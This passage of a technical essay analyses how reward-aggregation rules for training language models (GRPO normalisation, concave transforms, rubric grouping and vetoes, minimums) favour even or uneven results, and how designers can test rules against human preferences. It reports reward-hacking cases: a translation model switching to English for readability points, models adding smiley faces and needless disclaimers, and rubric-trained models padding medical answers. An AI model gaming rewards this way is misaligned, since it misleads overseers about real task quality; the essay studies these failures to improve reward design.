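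| Method | h(p) | Slope at 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 | (1.0, 0.30) | (0.75, 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | p | 1, 1, 1 | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| Rejection sampling, large groups | log p | 20, 2, 1.1 | −1.20 | −0.58 |
| GRPO, large groups | 2 arcsin √p | 4.6, 2, 4.6 | 4.30 | 4.19 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | no short formula | 2.5, 1.9, 2.5 | 2.77 | 3.06 |
| Division by the variance, large groups | log(p/(1 − p)) | 21, 4, 21 | infinite | 2.20 |
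| Pass@8 | 1 − (1 − p)^8 | 5.6, 0.06, nearly 0 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| GRPO with extra weight on hard questions | arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)) | 4.4, 1, 0.2 | 2.61 | 2.96 |

Only comparisons along a row mean anything, since each function has its own scale.

### When the shape of h matters

Davis and Recht play down the importance of h. If a model can learn to answer every question correctly, doing so is the best policy under every increasing h. The choice of h also can't matter when the collection has only one question. They compare the argument over GRPO and REINFORCE to an old one over two standard ways of training classifiers, which give comparable results with enough data. They see no reason to prefer any h to plain p, and they say the practical effect on a collection of many questions is hard to predict.

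The caveat applies to the best policy of a sufficiently capable model, which real training may not produce. A small model, for example, may lack the capacity to master every task. If the best it can do is either (1.0, 0.30) or (0.75, 0.75), h determines which one training favors.

Questions can also conflict. Suppose a model can't tell two kinds of question apart, and the right answer is A for 60 per cent of them and B for the rest. If it answers A with probability q, its success rates on the two kinds are q and 1 − q. The average is highest if it always answers A, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time. GRPO's function is also highest there, because its two halves mirror each other and the curvature cancels out. The logarithm is highest at q = 0.6, where the model gives each answer as often as it is right and succeeds only 52 per cent of the time. Under pass@8 the best q is about 0.51, which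 makes sense if someone will draw eight answers and pick out the right one. So a conflict between questions produces an inversion under GRPO only if the success rates that the model must trade off lie mostly above one half or mostly below it.

Finally, developers stop training long before it converges, and until then h affects which questions improve first. The pace depends on both the slope of h and the success rate p, because a rate near 0 or 1 is harder to move. In the simplest model of a question, with one adjustable parameter, the gradient for that parameter is the slope times p(1 − p). For GRPO in large groups, this is 0.5 at a success rate of 0.5 and 0.22 at 0.95, compared with 0.25 and 0.05 for plain REINFORCE. Both algorithms have the largest gradient on questions of medium difficulty, but GRPO's shrinks proportionally less toward the extremes.

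### Training with and without the division

A clean test for an inversion would train the same model with and without the division, keep the size of the updates equal, use questions that compete for the model's capacity, and compare both the average success rate and its spread. None of the experiments below does all of this or isolates an inversion in favour of uneven results, but they do show some of what the division changes.

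Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, were the first of these to object to dividing by the standard deviation. They named the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions the "question-level difficulty bias" and proposed Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), which leaves the division out, so that h reverts to p. Their training recipe brought a model with 7 billion parameters to 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition. Dr. GRPO also drops the division of each answer's contribution by its length, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

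*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed such choices one at a time for a model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 80 steps on school arithmetic problems. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, and standard GRPO reached 0.526. The gap between the two methods is about as large as the gap between the two Dr. GRPO runs. A test with one baseline run and a single accuracy figure also couldn't reveal a change in the spread across questions.

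A difference in results in any such comparison may reflect only a difference in learning speed. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong marks is never more than 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every advantage. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when one answer in the group is right, leaving out the division shrinks the advantages nearly threefold with groups of eight and up to about tenfold with groups of 64 to 128. The model trained without the division therefore learns more slowly unless the experimenters raise the learning rate to compensate.

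This affects the clearest published result by difficulty. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 questions, with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math, and trained on them for 150 steps in groups of eight answers. The average success rate on the hardest quarter of the questions rose to 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. A third method, DAPO, which draws new answers when a group's marks are all the same, was faster than both but needed 3.5 times as many answers. GRPO's advantage over Dr. GRPO fits the theory, since its function is concave at low success rates and should favour improving the weakest questions, but some of the gap probably comes from larger updates. More importantly, every simulated question has its own parameter, so improving one never worsens another. The simulation can show which questions improve first, but without trade-offs between questions it can't show whether an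 inversion would do lasting harm.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also change the policy that training settles on. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for diversity. With such rewards, the best policy is a mixture of answers, so there is no single perfect policy on which every h agrees. In the calculations, the division moved the final mixture of two answers by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Trained models with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the predicted mixtures for groups of four and eight. This is good evidence that normalisation can change what a real language model finally learns, not only how fast it learns. However, the result concerns the mixture of answers to one question, not success across several questions.

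A designer who drops the division to get a linear objective can still end up with a model that never earns one of its rewards. This happened in one experiment in *GDPO*, where Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Standard GRPO averaged 30.18 per cent accuracy over five runs and used the right format 76.33 per cent of the time. Without the division, accuracy was 29.26 per cent and the format was never right, down from 4.74 per cent before training. They attribute this to unstable training.

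### Normalising several rewards separately

When each answer earns several rewards, standard GRPO adds them up and divides the total by its standard deviation. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that each reward's influence on the advantage then depends on how much that reward varies. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.2 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second. MO-GRPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding, which makes both correlations 0.71.

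In one experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained three small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy (a score called BLEURT) and one for readability. A language model acting as judge then compared the translations with those of the untrained model. These are the results for the model based on Llama:

| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Judge prefers it to the untrained model |
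|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | (50%) |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words. In one example from Ichihara and colleagues, it abandoned Japanese altogether and wrote an English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

This failure can be explained without curvature, because the sum of the two scores is a bad measure of translation quality. GRPO's lopsided pair of scores beats MO-GRPO's more balanced pair, which resembles the inversion in question, but GRPO's pair also has the higher plain average, 0.75 against 0.675.

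The comparison between GRPO and Dr. GRPO is more relevant, because both train on the same sum. Across the three models for Japanese and two for Chinese, accuracy suffered less under Dr. GRPO in four cases and more in one. GRPO's division might encourage lopsided results, but step size is a simpler explanation, since one Dr. GRPO model finished with the same scores it started with, to two decimal places, and may have learned very little. The arcsine formula doesn't settle the question either, because it holds only for right-or-wrong rewards.

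*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) normalises each dimension of a learned model of human preferences separately. Its 8-billion-parameter model had a length-corrected win rate of 56.51 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.92 per cent for a model trained with GRPO. The two also used different kinds of reward model, so the gain may owe little to normalisation. Umer and colleagues prove that their method prefers a balanced policy to one that exploits a single dimension, provided that the balanced policy's weighted advantages on the other dimensions exceed its disadvantage on that one. This condition restates the conclusion, and any weighted sum would satisfy the same theorem.

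Normalising each reward separately fixes the scale of the rewards but adds curvature. Suppose each answer gets one pass/fail mark for correctness and another for format. By the same derivation as before, dividing each mark by its own standard deviation trains the model to maximise the sum of 2 arcsin √p over the two marks, where p is the pass rate for each. In large groups, a model that always formats its answers correctly but is right only 30 per cent of the time would then score higher than one that succeeds at each 75 per cent of the time. The inversion is now between two rewards for the same question, and the plain sum of the rewards does not produce it.

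GDPO normalises in this way and then rescales the advantages across the whole batch. Liu, Dong and colleagues introduced it because standard GRPO discards information. If two answers have total rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO gives them the same advantages as if the totals were 0 and 2, although the better answer earns only one reward in the first case and both in the second.

One test of GDPO used mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29.8 per cent on AIME, and 91.5 per cent of its answers were over the limit. GRPO lowered accuracy to 23.1 per cent and the share of over-long answers to 10.8 per cent. GDPO kept accuracy at 29.4 per cent, with 6.5 per cent of answers over the limit. On another model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, both methods lowered accuracy, from 63.7 per cent to 54.6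 with GRPO and 56.9 with GDPO. GDPO generally did better, so in these experiments any harm from its added curvature was smaller than the benefit of keeping the rewards separate. The groups had 16 answers, which also reduces the curvature.

Under both methods, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped. In a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed this preference for the easier reward, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu, Dong and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the untrained model's 55.4 per cent, but it also raised the share of over-long answers from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

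## Do rules that favour even results solve the problem?

A convex function can lead an agent to neglect some of its tasks. A concave function, or a rule that gives no reward unless every task goes well, is meant to prevent this. Several groups have trained language models on such rules, with some success where one bad failure spoils the whole result. But these rules also create inversions, some larger than those they prevent. The figures below are illustrative calculations unless credited to a source.

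### What a plain sum permits

A plain sum ignores how evenly the points are spread across tasks, so (6, 6), (8, 4) and (10, 2) all score 12. Similarly, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that when developers grade answers against a checklist and add up the points, answers that pass quite different items can earn the same reward.

An agent trained on a plain sum will therefore neglect a task whenever specialising gives a higher total. Suppose it has one unit of effort to divide between two tasks, and effort e on a task yields an outcome of 10e². An even split gives 2.5 on each task, 5 in total, while putting all the effort into one task gives 10 and 0, so the agent specialises. The result is as uneven as it could be, but there is no inversion, because specialising raises the average. If effort e yields 10√e instead, an even split gives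 about 7.1 on each task, 14.1 in total, so an agent trained on the same sum divides its effort equally.

Weighting the tasks doesn't produce balance in the first case. The weighted total is a convex function of the split for any weights, so it is highest when one task gets everything. The weights only determine which task that is. A sum of logarithms makes the even split best, but the average outcome then falls from 5 to 2.5.

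Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* describes this kind of neglect in AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to improve programs by repeated scoring and selection. If a user's objective is a weighted sum of three sub-scores, AlphaEvolve may raise the second and ignore the other two. Google Cloud classes this as reward hacking and advises lowering the weight of the favoured sub-score, which may take two or three trial runs. This advice assumes that the user's original weights were wrong, because if they were right, the lopsided program is the better one. And if specialising raises the total score as steeply as in the effort example, new weights would only move the neglect to another sub-score.

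### A curve from economics

Economists usually assume that each extra unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the one before. The Inada conditions are a strong version of this assumption. Under them, more bread always helps, but the benefit of each extra gram shrinks towards zero as the supply grows and rises without limit as the supply approaches zero.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, built a reward function on this idea. They objected that a plain sum lets several mildly good scores hide one terrible score, and that it pays as much for improving a satisfactory score as for repairing a bad one. Their transformation of a reward r is

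β(r − τ) if r is at most τ

U(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ

where U(c) = (c^(1 − γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or ln c when γ is 1. The threshold τ marks an acceptable reward, β sets the price of falling short of it, and γ sets how quickly further gains lose value. U belongs to the family that Atkinson used for incomes, with γ as the degree of inequality aversion.

The best-performing settings were β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0. They turn a reward of −1 into −2, a reward of 1 into 0.69 and a reward of 3 into 1.39. Below the threshold the function is a straight line, so it does not meet the condition about the first crumbs of bread. It also does not favour even results there. If both rewards are transformed this way, shortfalls of 1 and 5 points lower the total by as much as two shortfalls of 3.

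Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the function on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with one learned reward for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They transformed only the harmlessness reward and compared the result with a model trained on the plain sum. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, judged pairs of answers. On harmlessness, it rated 55 per cent of the pairs as ties and preferred the transformed model in 75 per cent of the rest. On helpfulness, it preferred the transformed model in 52 per cent of the pairs that were not ties. The model trained on the plain sum had learned tricks such as adding smiley faces, the phrase "I hope this helps!" and irrelevant disclaimers, including a warning that it was not a doctor in reply to a remark about food and culture.

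This is only weak evidence for the curve itself. The plain sum used equal weights, while the transformation's settings came from a search, so a plain sum with double the weight on harmlessness might have done as well. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also tried each half of the function alone. With the steeper penalty below the threshold but no flattening above it, the model won 65 per cent of decided pairs on harmlessness and 60 per cent on helpfulness, about as good overall as the full version. With the flattening but no steeper penalty, it learned to dodge questions and won only 7 per cent of decided pairs on helpfulness. Something else in the training must have contributed to that low helpfulness score, because this version never gives more reward for an extra point of harmlessness than the plain sum does.

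### Requiring every quality at once

A year earlier, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) had derived a similar curve from probability in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They began with the Bradley-Terry model, the usual way of learning a reward from human choices. It fits a reward r so that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function.

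Only differences in r affect this model's predictions. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to one question leaves the predicted choices unchanged, but it would change the effect of applying a curved function to those rewards. Wang and colleagues therefore first centre the reward by subtracting the reward of a good-enough reference answer. The sigmoid of the centred reward is the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference, which Wang and colleagues treat as the probability that the new answer is good.

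The logarithm comes from the way such training works. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting away from its starting point. With that penalty, the ideal result of training on a reward u is to multiply the starting probability of each answer by e^(u/k), where k is the strength of the penalty, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. To make good answers more likely in proportion to a power of their probability of being good, u has to be the logarithm of that probability:

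u = log σ(r − r_ref)

With several qualities, the designer adds these logarithms, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities. If people's judgements of an answer's qualities are independent, the product is the probability that the answer is good in every respect. Wang and colleagues compare an answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 to one with 0.45 and 0.99. The sums of their raw rewards are equal, but the products are 0.81 and about 0.45, so training on the transformed sum favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8.

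In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their baseline was the best weighted sum of the raw rewards, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, which is fairer than using only equal weights. An answer counted as a success if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed rewards produced more successes at every distance from the starting model. They also did better when Wang and colleagues skipped the training and picked the best of up to 191 answers from the starting model. This method leaves little room to exploit errors in the reward, so the advantage there probably comes from requiring both qualities. However, the definition of success also requires both, so the experiment can't show whether balance is worth a lower average.

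The formulas differ in how far success on one task can make up for failure on another. Suppose the rewards on two tasks start at the threshold or reference level and go through the same function, and the first reward then falls. The table gives the gain on the second task that would leave the total unchanged.

| Rule | First task falls by 1 | First task falls by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 3 |
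| Double slope below the threshold, no flattening | 2 | 6 |
| Inada-inspired, best settings | 6.4 | 402 |
| Log-sigmoid | 2.6 | No gain is enough |
| Minimum | No gain is enough | No gain is enough |

Under the log-sigmoid, even an unlimited gain can't make up for a fall of more than about 1.1 points.

A later test of the log-sigmoid was less favourable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B on a single learned reward, so they tested resistance to errors in the reward but not the combining of several rewards. Another model compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model, with a correction for length. The model trained on the raw reward won 0.1 per cent of the comparisons, because it had learned to exploit the reward. The log-sigmoid gave 47.6 per cent, slightly worse than no training, and the plain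 sigmoid of the centred reward gave 70.8 per cent. Rescaling rewards by their running minimum and maximum gave 67.0 per cent without any curve, so much of the benefit probably comes from keeping the rewards small.

The sigmoid won that test, but it would be a poor way to combine tasks because it is convex below its midpoint. If two tasks are both 2 points below the reference, their sigmoid scores total 0.24. If one drops to 5 points below and the other rises to half a point above, their average raw reward falls but the total rises to 0.63. The log-sigmoid correctly gives the second outcome a lower total.

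### Checklists and vetoes

For open-ended work such as medical advice, developers often train models using a rubric, a checklist that a second language model marks item by item. The reward is usually a weighted share of the items passed, as in the formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The rubric-writing instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) define an essential item as one whose "omission invalidates the response". Under a weighted sum, however, a response that omits an essential item loses only that item's points.

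*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures the damage this does. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with a weighted sum and scored the model on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria. The score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria of the kind used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria written by practising doctors and never used in training, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case.

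This happens because a sum gives a fixed reward for each item, however hard the item is. A reminder to drink enough can add as much reward as the right decision about whether to go to hospital, and it is far easier to produce. In answers from the untrained model, inserting the name of a relevant item without any analysis raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

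The next step was to group the items without rewording them and give credit for a group only if every item in it passed. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, about a third of the way back to the untrained model's score. Rewriting each group as a single description, with a clause that withholds credit if the answer has a serious fault, gave 36.8. Cutting the length of the answers by 42 per cent or changing the weights made almost no difference, so how the items are combined does seem to matter.

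It is less clear that strictness matters. Partial credit for each group gave 36.3, and asking the grader for one overall mark on the unchanged checklist gave 36.7. The only thing these versions share is that they stop rewarding items one at a time. All of them also left the model well below its untrained score. The reward still adds up the groups, so extra material still raises it, and the answers remained about three times as long as before training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* had attributed the same reversal to rubrics that omit important faults, and a partial recovery is consistent with that explanation too.

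Grouping can also give a higher score to an answer that passes fewer items. Suppose a checklist has six equally valuable items in two groups of three, and a group earns its half of the marks only if all three items pass. An answer that passes two items in each group earns nothing, while one that passes all three in one group and none in the other earns half the marks. The rule requires even results within a group but, like a convex function, rewards uneven results across groups. The expected reward for improving an item is proportional to the chance that the rest of its group passes, so a model gains most by finishing a nearly complete group and very little by starting on its worst one.

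Other recent methods use vetoes. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, set the reward to zero if an answer to a question about an image fails one essential item or only partly satisfies two. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by 1 or 0 for each rule against a known hack, and in *V-Rubrics* (2026) a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the answer and for the positive items. Yu, Wang and colleagues raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with training on final answers alone, but they also changed the grading and the scaling of scores, so the veto may account for little of the gain.

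### The minimum as the limit

The minimum is what remains when a concave rule becomes infinitely averse to inequality. For the result set (9, 1), the equally distributed equivalent under Atkinson's family falls steadily as the aversion rises:

| Inequality aversion | 0 (average) | 0.5 | 1 (logarithm) | 2 | 5 | Unlimited (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent of (9, 1) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.19 | 1 |

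Developers use the minimum. *MetaRubric* (2026), for example, takes the lowest of three assessments of each item, then adds up the items. The three assessments describe the same item, so a low mark on any of them may be a good reason to withhold credit. The minimum is harder to train on across separate tasks, because the reward depends entirely on the weakest task and improving any other earns nothing.

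If the agent never gets its weakest task right, the reward is always zero and the agent learns nothing about the other tasks. *RuACT* (2026) notes a milder form of this under a weighted sum. When training compares several answers to the same question, the model learns nothing from an item that every answer fails, because the item's contribution cancels out whatever its weight. In one test, Qwen3-4B satisfied such items 1.13 per cent of the time, and 91.25 per cent once the prompt stated them. The useful behaviour has to occur before any aggregation rule can reward it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a related problem when the whole checklist was merged into one all-or-nothing group. In about two-thirds of the sets of answers, every answer earned the same reward, and the trained model covered less of the checklist than it did with several groups.

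Strict rules also magnify grading errors. The trained grader that Yu and colleagues used judged 95.0 per cent of individual items correctly, but it got every item right for only 87.3 per cent of answers, with about three items per question. If a grader had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing each satisfied item, a perfect answer graded on 20 essential items would avoid a veto only 36 per cent of the time.

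### What balance can cost

An earlier proof showed that every curved function produces inversions. With concave rules, the inversions favour even results. A sum of logarithms ranks (4, 4) above (9, 1.7) because the two rewards multiply to 16 in the first case and 15.3 in the second. The second result has the higher average, 5.35 against 4. An agent that moves from (9, 1.7) to (4, 4) therefore loses 5 points on one task and gains only 2.3 on the other, but its aggregate reward rises.

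The minimum favours even results much more strongly. It ranks (3, 3) above (2.9, 100), so the agent would give up 97 points on one task to gain a tenth of a point on the other. On a scale from 0 to 10, it ranks (0.01, 0.01) above (0, 10), which lowers the average by nearly 5 points. With 100 tasks the loss can approach 9.9 points, because the minimum ranks a score of 0.01 on every task above 99 perfect scores and one zero. Summing squares never lowers the average by more than 2.5 points on the same scale, so replacing it with the minimum makes the worst case worse for a designer who wants a high average.

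Rewarding an agent on the minimum of its scores also does not guarantee that it will focus on what matters, since the model that Li and colleagues trained on the minimum of correctness and brevity still learned to guess.

### Average, balance or breakthrough

The right rule depends on what people will do with the results. If gains are interchangeable, the average is right and balance has no value of its own. For example, if an hour is worth the same on two projects, an agent that saves ten hours on one and none on the other has saved as much as an agent that saves five on each. On ResearchQA, a test of research answers where breadth is part of the aim, the model trained on a weighted sum scored 62.9 and the model trained on grouped criteria scored 61.1.

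Concave rules and vetoes suit tasks that are parts of one whole. For example, good advice about rest and fluids doesn't help a patient who needed an ambulance. Sums are more misleading in some cases than in others, even when their uses are similar. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that training on summed rubrics lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

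A convex rule is right when the only aim is a single success, as in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' search for a record-breaking algorithm. In that case, rewards of (10, 1) should score higher than (6, 6). The same rule would be a mistake for an agent whose tasks each serve a different customer, because an excellent result for one customer doesn't make up for failing another.

Many designers want two of these things at once, such as a high average with no disasters. A floor under each task comes closer to this than a minimum does. Suppose the reward is zero if either result is below 3, and the average of the two results otherwise. Then (3, 100) rightly beats (50, 50), which the minimum would rank first. But (2.9, 100) still loses to (3, 3), and an agent at (0, 0) gains nothing by reaching (2.9, 2.9). If 2.9 is a disaster, the designer may accept both drawbacks. If it is only slightly worse than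 3, the reward can fall more steeply below 3 instead of dropping to zero, which ranks (2.9, 100) above (3, 3) and still rewards the agent for every improvement towards 3.

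## How can a designer check a rule against human judgement?

A designer choosing between an average, a floor and a convex rule has to know which results people prefer. The designer can ask people before training, then compare their answers with the rule's scores. The calculations about result sets below are illustrative, and the other figures come from the studies named.

### A crash or a parked car

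*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for reward functions, two of which need only a calculator. In the simpler of these two, the designer picks two trajectories (complete courses of events) that nearly everyone would rank in the same order and calculates the total reward for each. If the trajectory people think is worse doesn't get the lower total, the reward function has a flaw.

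Knox and colleagues tried this check on research into self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications, examined 10 closely and could calculate total rewards for 9. They compared a trajectory in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Presumably everyone would prefer the car to stay parked, but 7 of the 9 reward functions gave the crash a higher total.

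In Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a car earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 point for crashing, so it ends with 3 points, while a parked car has 0. One of the seven published reward functions gives up to 5 points for every tenth of a second at a suitable speed and subtracts 10 for a collision. A collision therefore cancels the points from about a fifth of a second of good driving.

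The main problem in these cases is that crash penalties are too small, not that the functions are nonlinear. But the check uses only the final totals, so it works just as well on a sum of squares.

### How much risk is acceptable?

The two reward functions that ranked the trajectories correctly could still encourage dangerous driving. To find out, Knox and colleagues add a third trajectory, in which the car reaches its destination. Let A be the crash, B the parked car and C the successful trip, and let G be the total reward. For some probability p, a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise has the same expected reward as B:

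G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A)

This p is the indifference point. Solving for it gives

p = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A))

In an example from Knox and colleagues, a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and a successful trip 10, so p is 5/20, or 0.25. Driving therefore scores higher on average than staying parked if more than one trip in four succeeds. If a full trip is 1 km and crashes happen halfway, a car that crashes every 0.83 km would score the same on average as one that stays parked.

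Knox and colleagues compared the published reward functions with American accident statistics. The law lets 16- and 17-year-olds drive but forbids them to drive drunk, so the crash rates of sober and drunk teenagers give rough bounds on the risk that society accepts. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- to 17-year-old. Even the strictest would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

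A penalty can look severe and still be too weak. One of the two reward functions that passed the simpler check gives 1 point for crossing a junction and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Suppose a crossing takes 5 seconds and a car that never moves waits out the 20-second limit. Success is then worth 0.75, waiting −1 and a crash halfway about −10.1, so p is about 0.84. Driving scores higher than waiting even if the car crashes on one crossing in seven.

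Much harsher penalties might stop the agent from learning. An untrained agent crashes often, so it may learn that its best option is never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. In their view, the true reward describes the task, so it shouldn't depend on how good the agent currently is. This is a sensible answer, but they leave testing it to future work.

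### Asking about result sets

The same checks work on an aggregation rule. Suppose an agent translates manuals for two customers and the designer plans to train it on the sum of squared scores.

1. Explain what the scores mean. For example, a 10 is ready to print, a 6 needs an hour of editing and a 1 is useless.
2. Ask people whether they would rather have (6, 6) or (10, 1), without showing them the rule's scores.
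3. Compare their choice with the rule's scores of 72 and 101. If they choose (6, 6), the rule has this pair in the wrong order. If they choose (10, 1), the squares are right and the plain average would be wrong.
4. Ask which even result (m, m) is exactly as good as (10, 0), and compare the answer with the rule's.

A rule that sums squared rewards scores (10, 0) the same as (7.07, 7.07), so its equally distributed equivalent of (10, 0) is 7.07. The designer can find a person's equivalent through a series of choices. Someone who prefers (5, 5) to (10, 0) might next compare (3, 3) with (10, 0), and so on until neither option seems better.

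The answer shows which way the rule is wrong and by how much. The power that would match the answer is ln 2 / ln(10/m).

| A person's answer, m | Matching power | Even results that squares misrank against (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | Between 3 and 7.07 |
| 5 | 1 (plain sum) | Between 5 and 7.07 |
| 7.07 | 2 (squares) | None |
| 8 | 3.1 | Between 7.07 and 8 |

A designer can always find a power that matches one answer, so testing whether a power is the right kind of function takes a second question. For instance, an answer of 4 gives a power of about 0.76, which predicts that the same person will find (8, 2) about as good as (4.8, 4.8). If the person instead finds (8, 2) about as good as (3, 3), no power fits both answers.

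The indifference point can be used here too. Suppose the safe result is (6, 6), and the gamble gives (10, 10) if it succeeds and (0, 0) if it fails. If training squares each episode's results and adds them (ESR), the three scores are 72, 200 and 0, so the agent is indifferent when the success probability p is 0.36. Someone who cares only about the average would want a success probability of at least 0.6. At a probability of 0.5, the agent would score higher on average by gambling, although its expected outcome on each task would fall from 6 to 5.

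The formula doesn't apply if training squares the long-run averages (SER), because a gamble's score is then no longer the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. A gamble with success probability p has average outcomes of (10p, 10p), which score 200p². This equals 72 at p = 0.6, the same probability as for the plain average. The designer has to score the gamble the same way training will.

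People's answers can also favour a convex rule. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway to the destination with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. A reward proportional to distance scores the two equally, but they would rather have the second car for their own commutes. If a full trip scores 10, they prefer an even chance of 10 or 0 to a certain 5. Squaring each trip's score before averaging also ranks the second car higher, with 50 against 25 for the first.

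### Disagreement, wording and scale

The parked car makes a good test because hardly anyone would disagree about it. People may well disagree about whether (6, 6) is better than (10, 1), especially if the two tasks serve different people. The customer whose manual scores 10 has little reason to choose (6, 6). Knox and colleagues note that passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators all have a stake in how a car drives, and that the weight of their interests varies from place to place. When people disagree, any rule will conflict with some of their judgements, so the designer has to decide whose judgements count.

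How much people disagree depends on the question. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the authors rated videos of simulated robots. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot completed its task, but only 0.54 on whether it did so naturally. Some cases were easy to judge, such as the humanoid robots, where 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were zero. With only two raters, the exact correlations don't mean much, but it makes sense that it's easier to judge whether a robot worked than whether it worked as you expected.

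People can also miss things that matter. In the same study, a robot that scratched a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see in a video, and a list of scores such as (10, 1) shows even less, so people need to know what the scores mean before they rank anything.

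The wording of a question may also change the answer. "One perfect manual and one blank" and "one customer gets nothing" can describe the same result, and if a designer gets different answers to them, neither answer is very reliable. Knox and colleagues warn that surveys depend on biased self-reports, and suggest that observing what people do, such as whether passengers use the service again, may be better.

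Adding a constant to every score changes how a rule that squares scores ranks the results, so the designer should also apply the rule to scores on the scale that training will use.

A pair that the rule ranks in the wrong order proves that the rule has a flaw, but doesn't show how serious it is. Knox and colleagues suggest that the flaw is serious if people strongly prefer one of the two options. Finding the even result that a person considers as good as an uneven one gives a more precise measure. If a person considers (10, 0) as good as (5, 5), but the rule treats it as equal to (7.07, 7.07), an agent that chooses (10, 0) can lose up to 2.07 points per task by that person's judgement. Neither check shows whether the agent will ever face that choice.

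### Why not just watch what the agent does?

Most designers use trial and error. They write a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the reward and try again. All eight driving-research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92 per cent of the 24 experts surveyed did too.

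Watching a trained agent is an unreliable check on a rule, because the agent's behaviour depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward. For example, an agent trained on squares may stay at (6, 6) if it learns in small steps, and a designer who watches it will conclude that the rule works. A different algorithm or a longer training run may then find (10, 1). Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train the final agent for longer than the ones they used for tuning, which makes this problem more likely.

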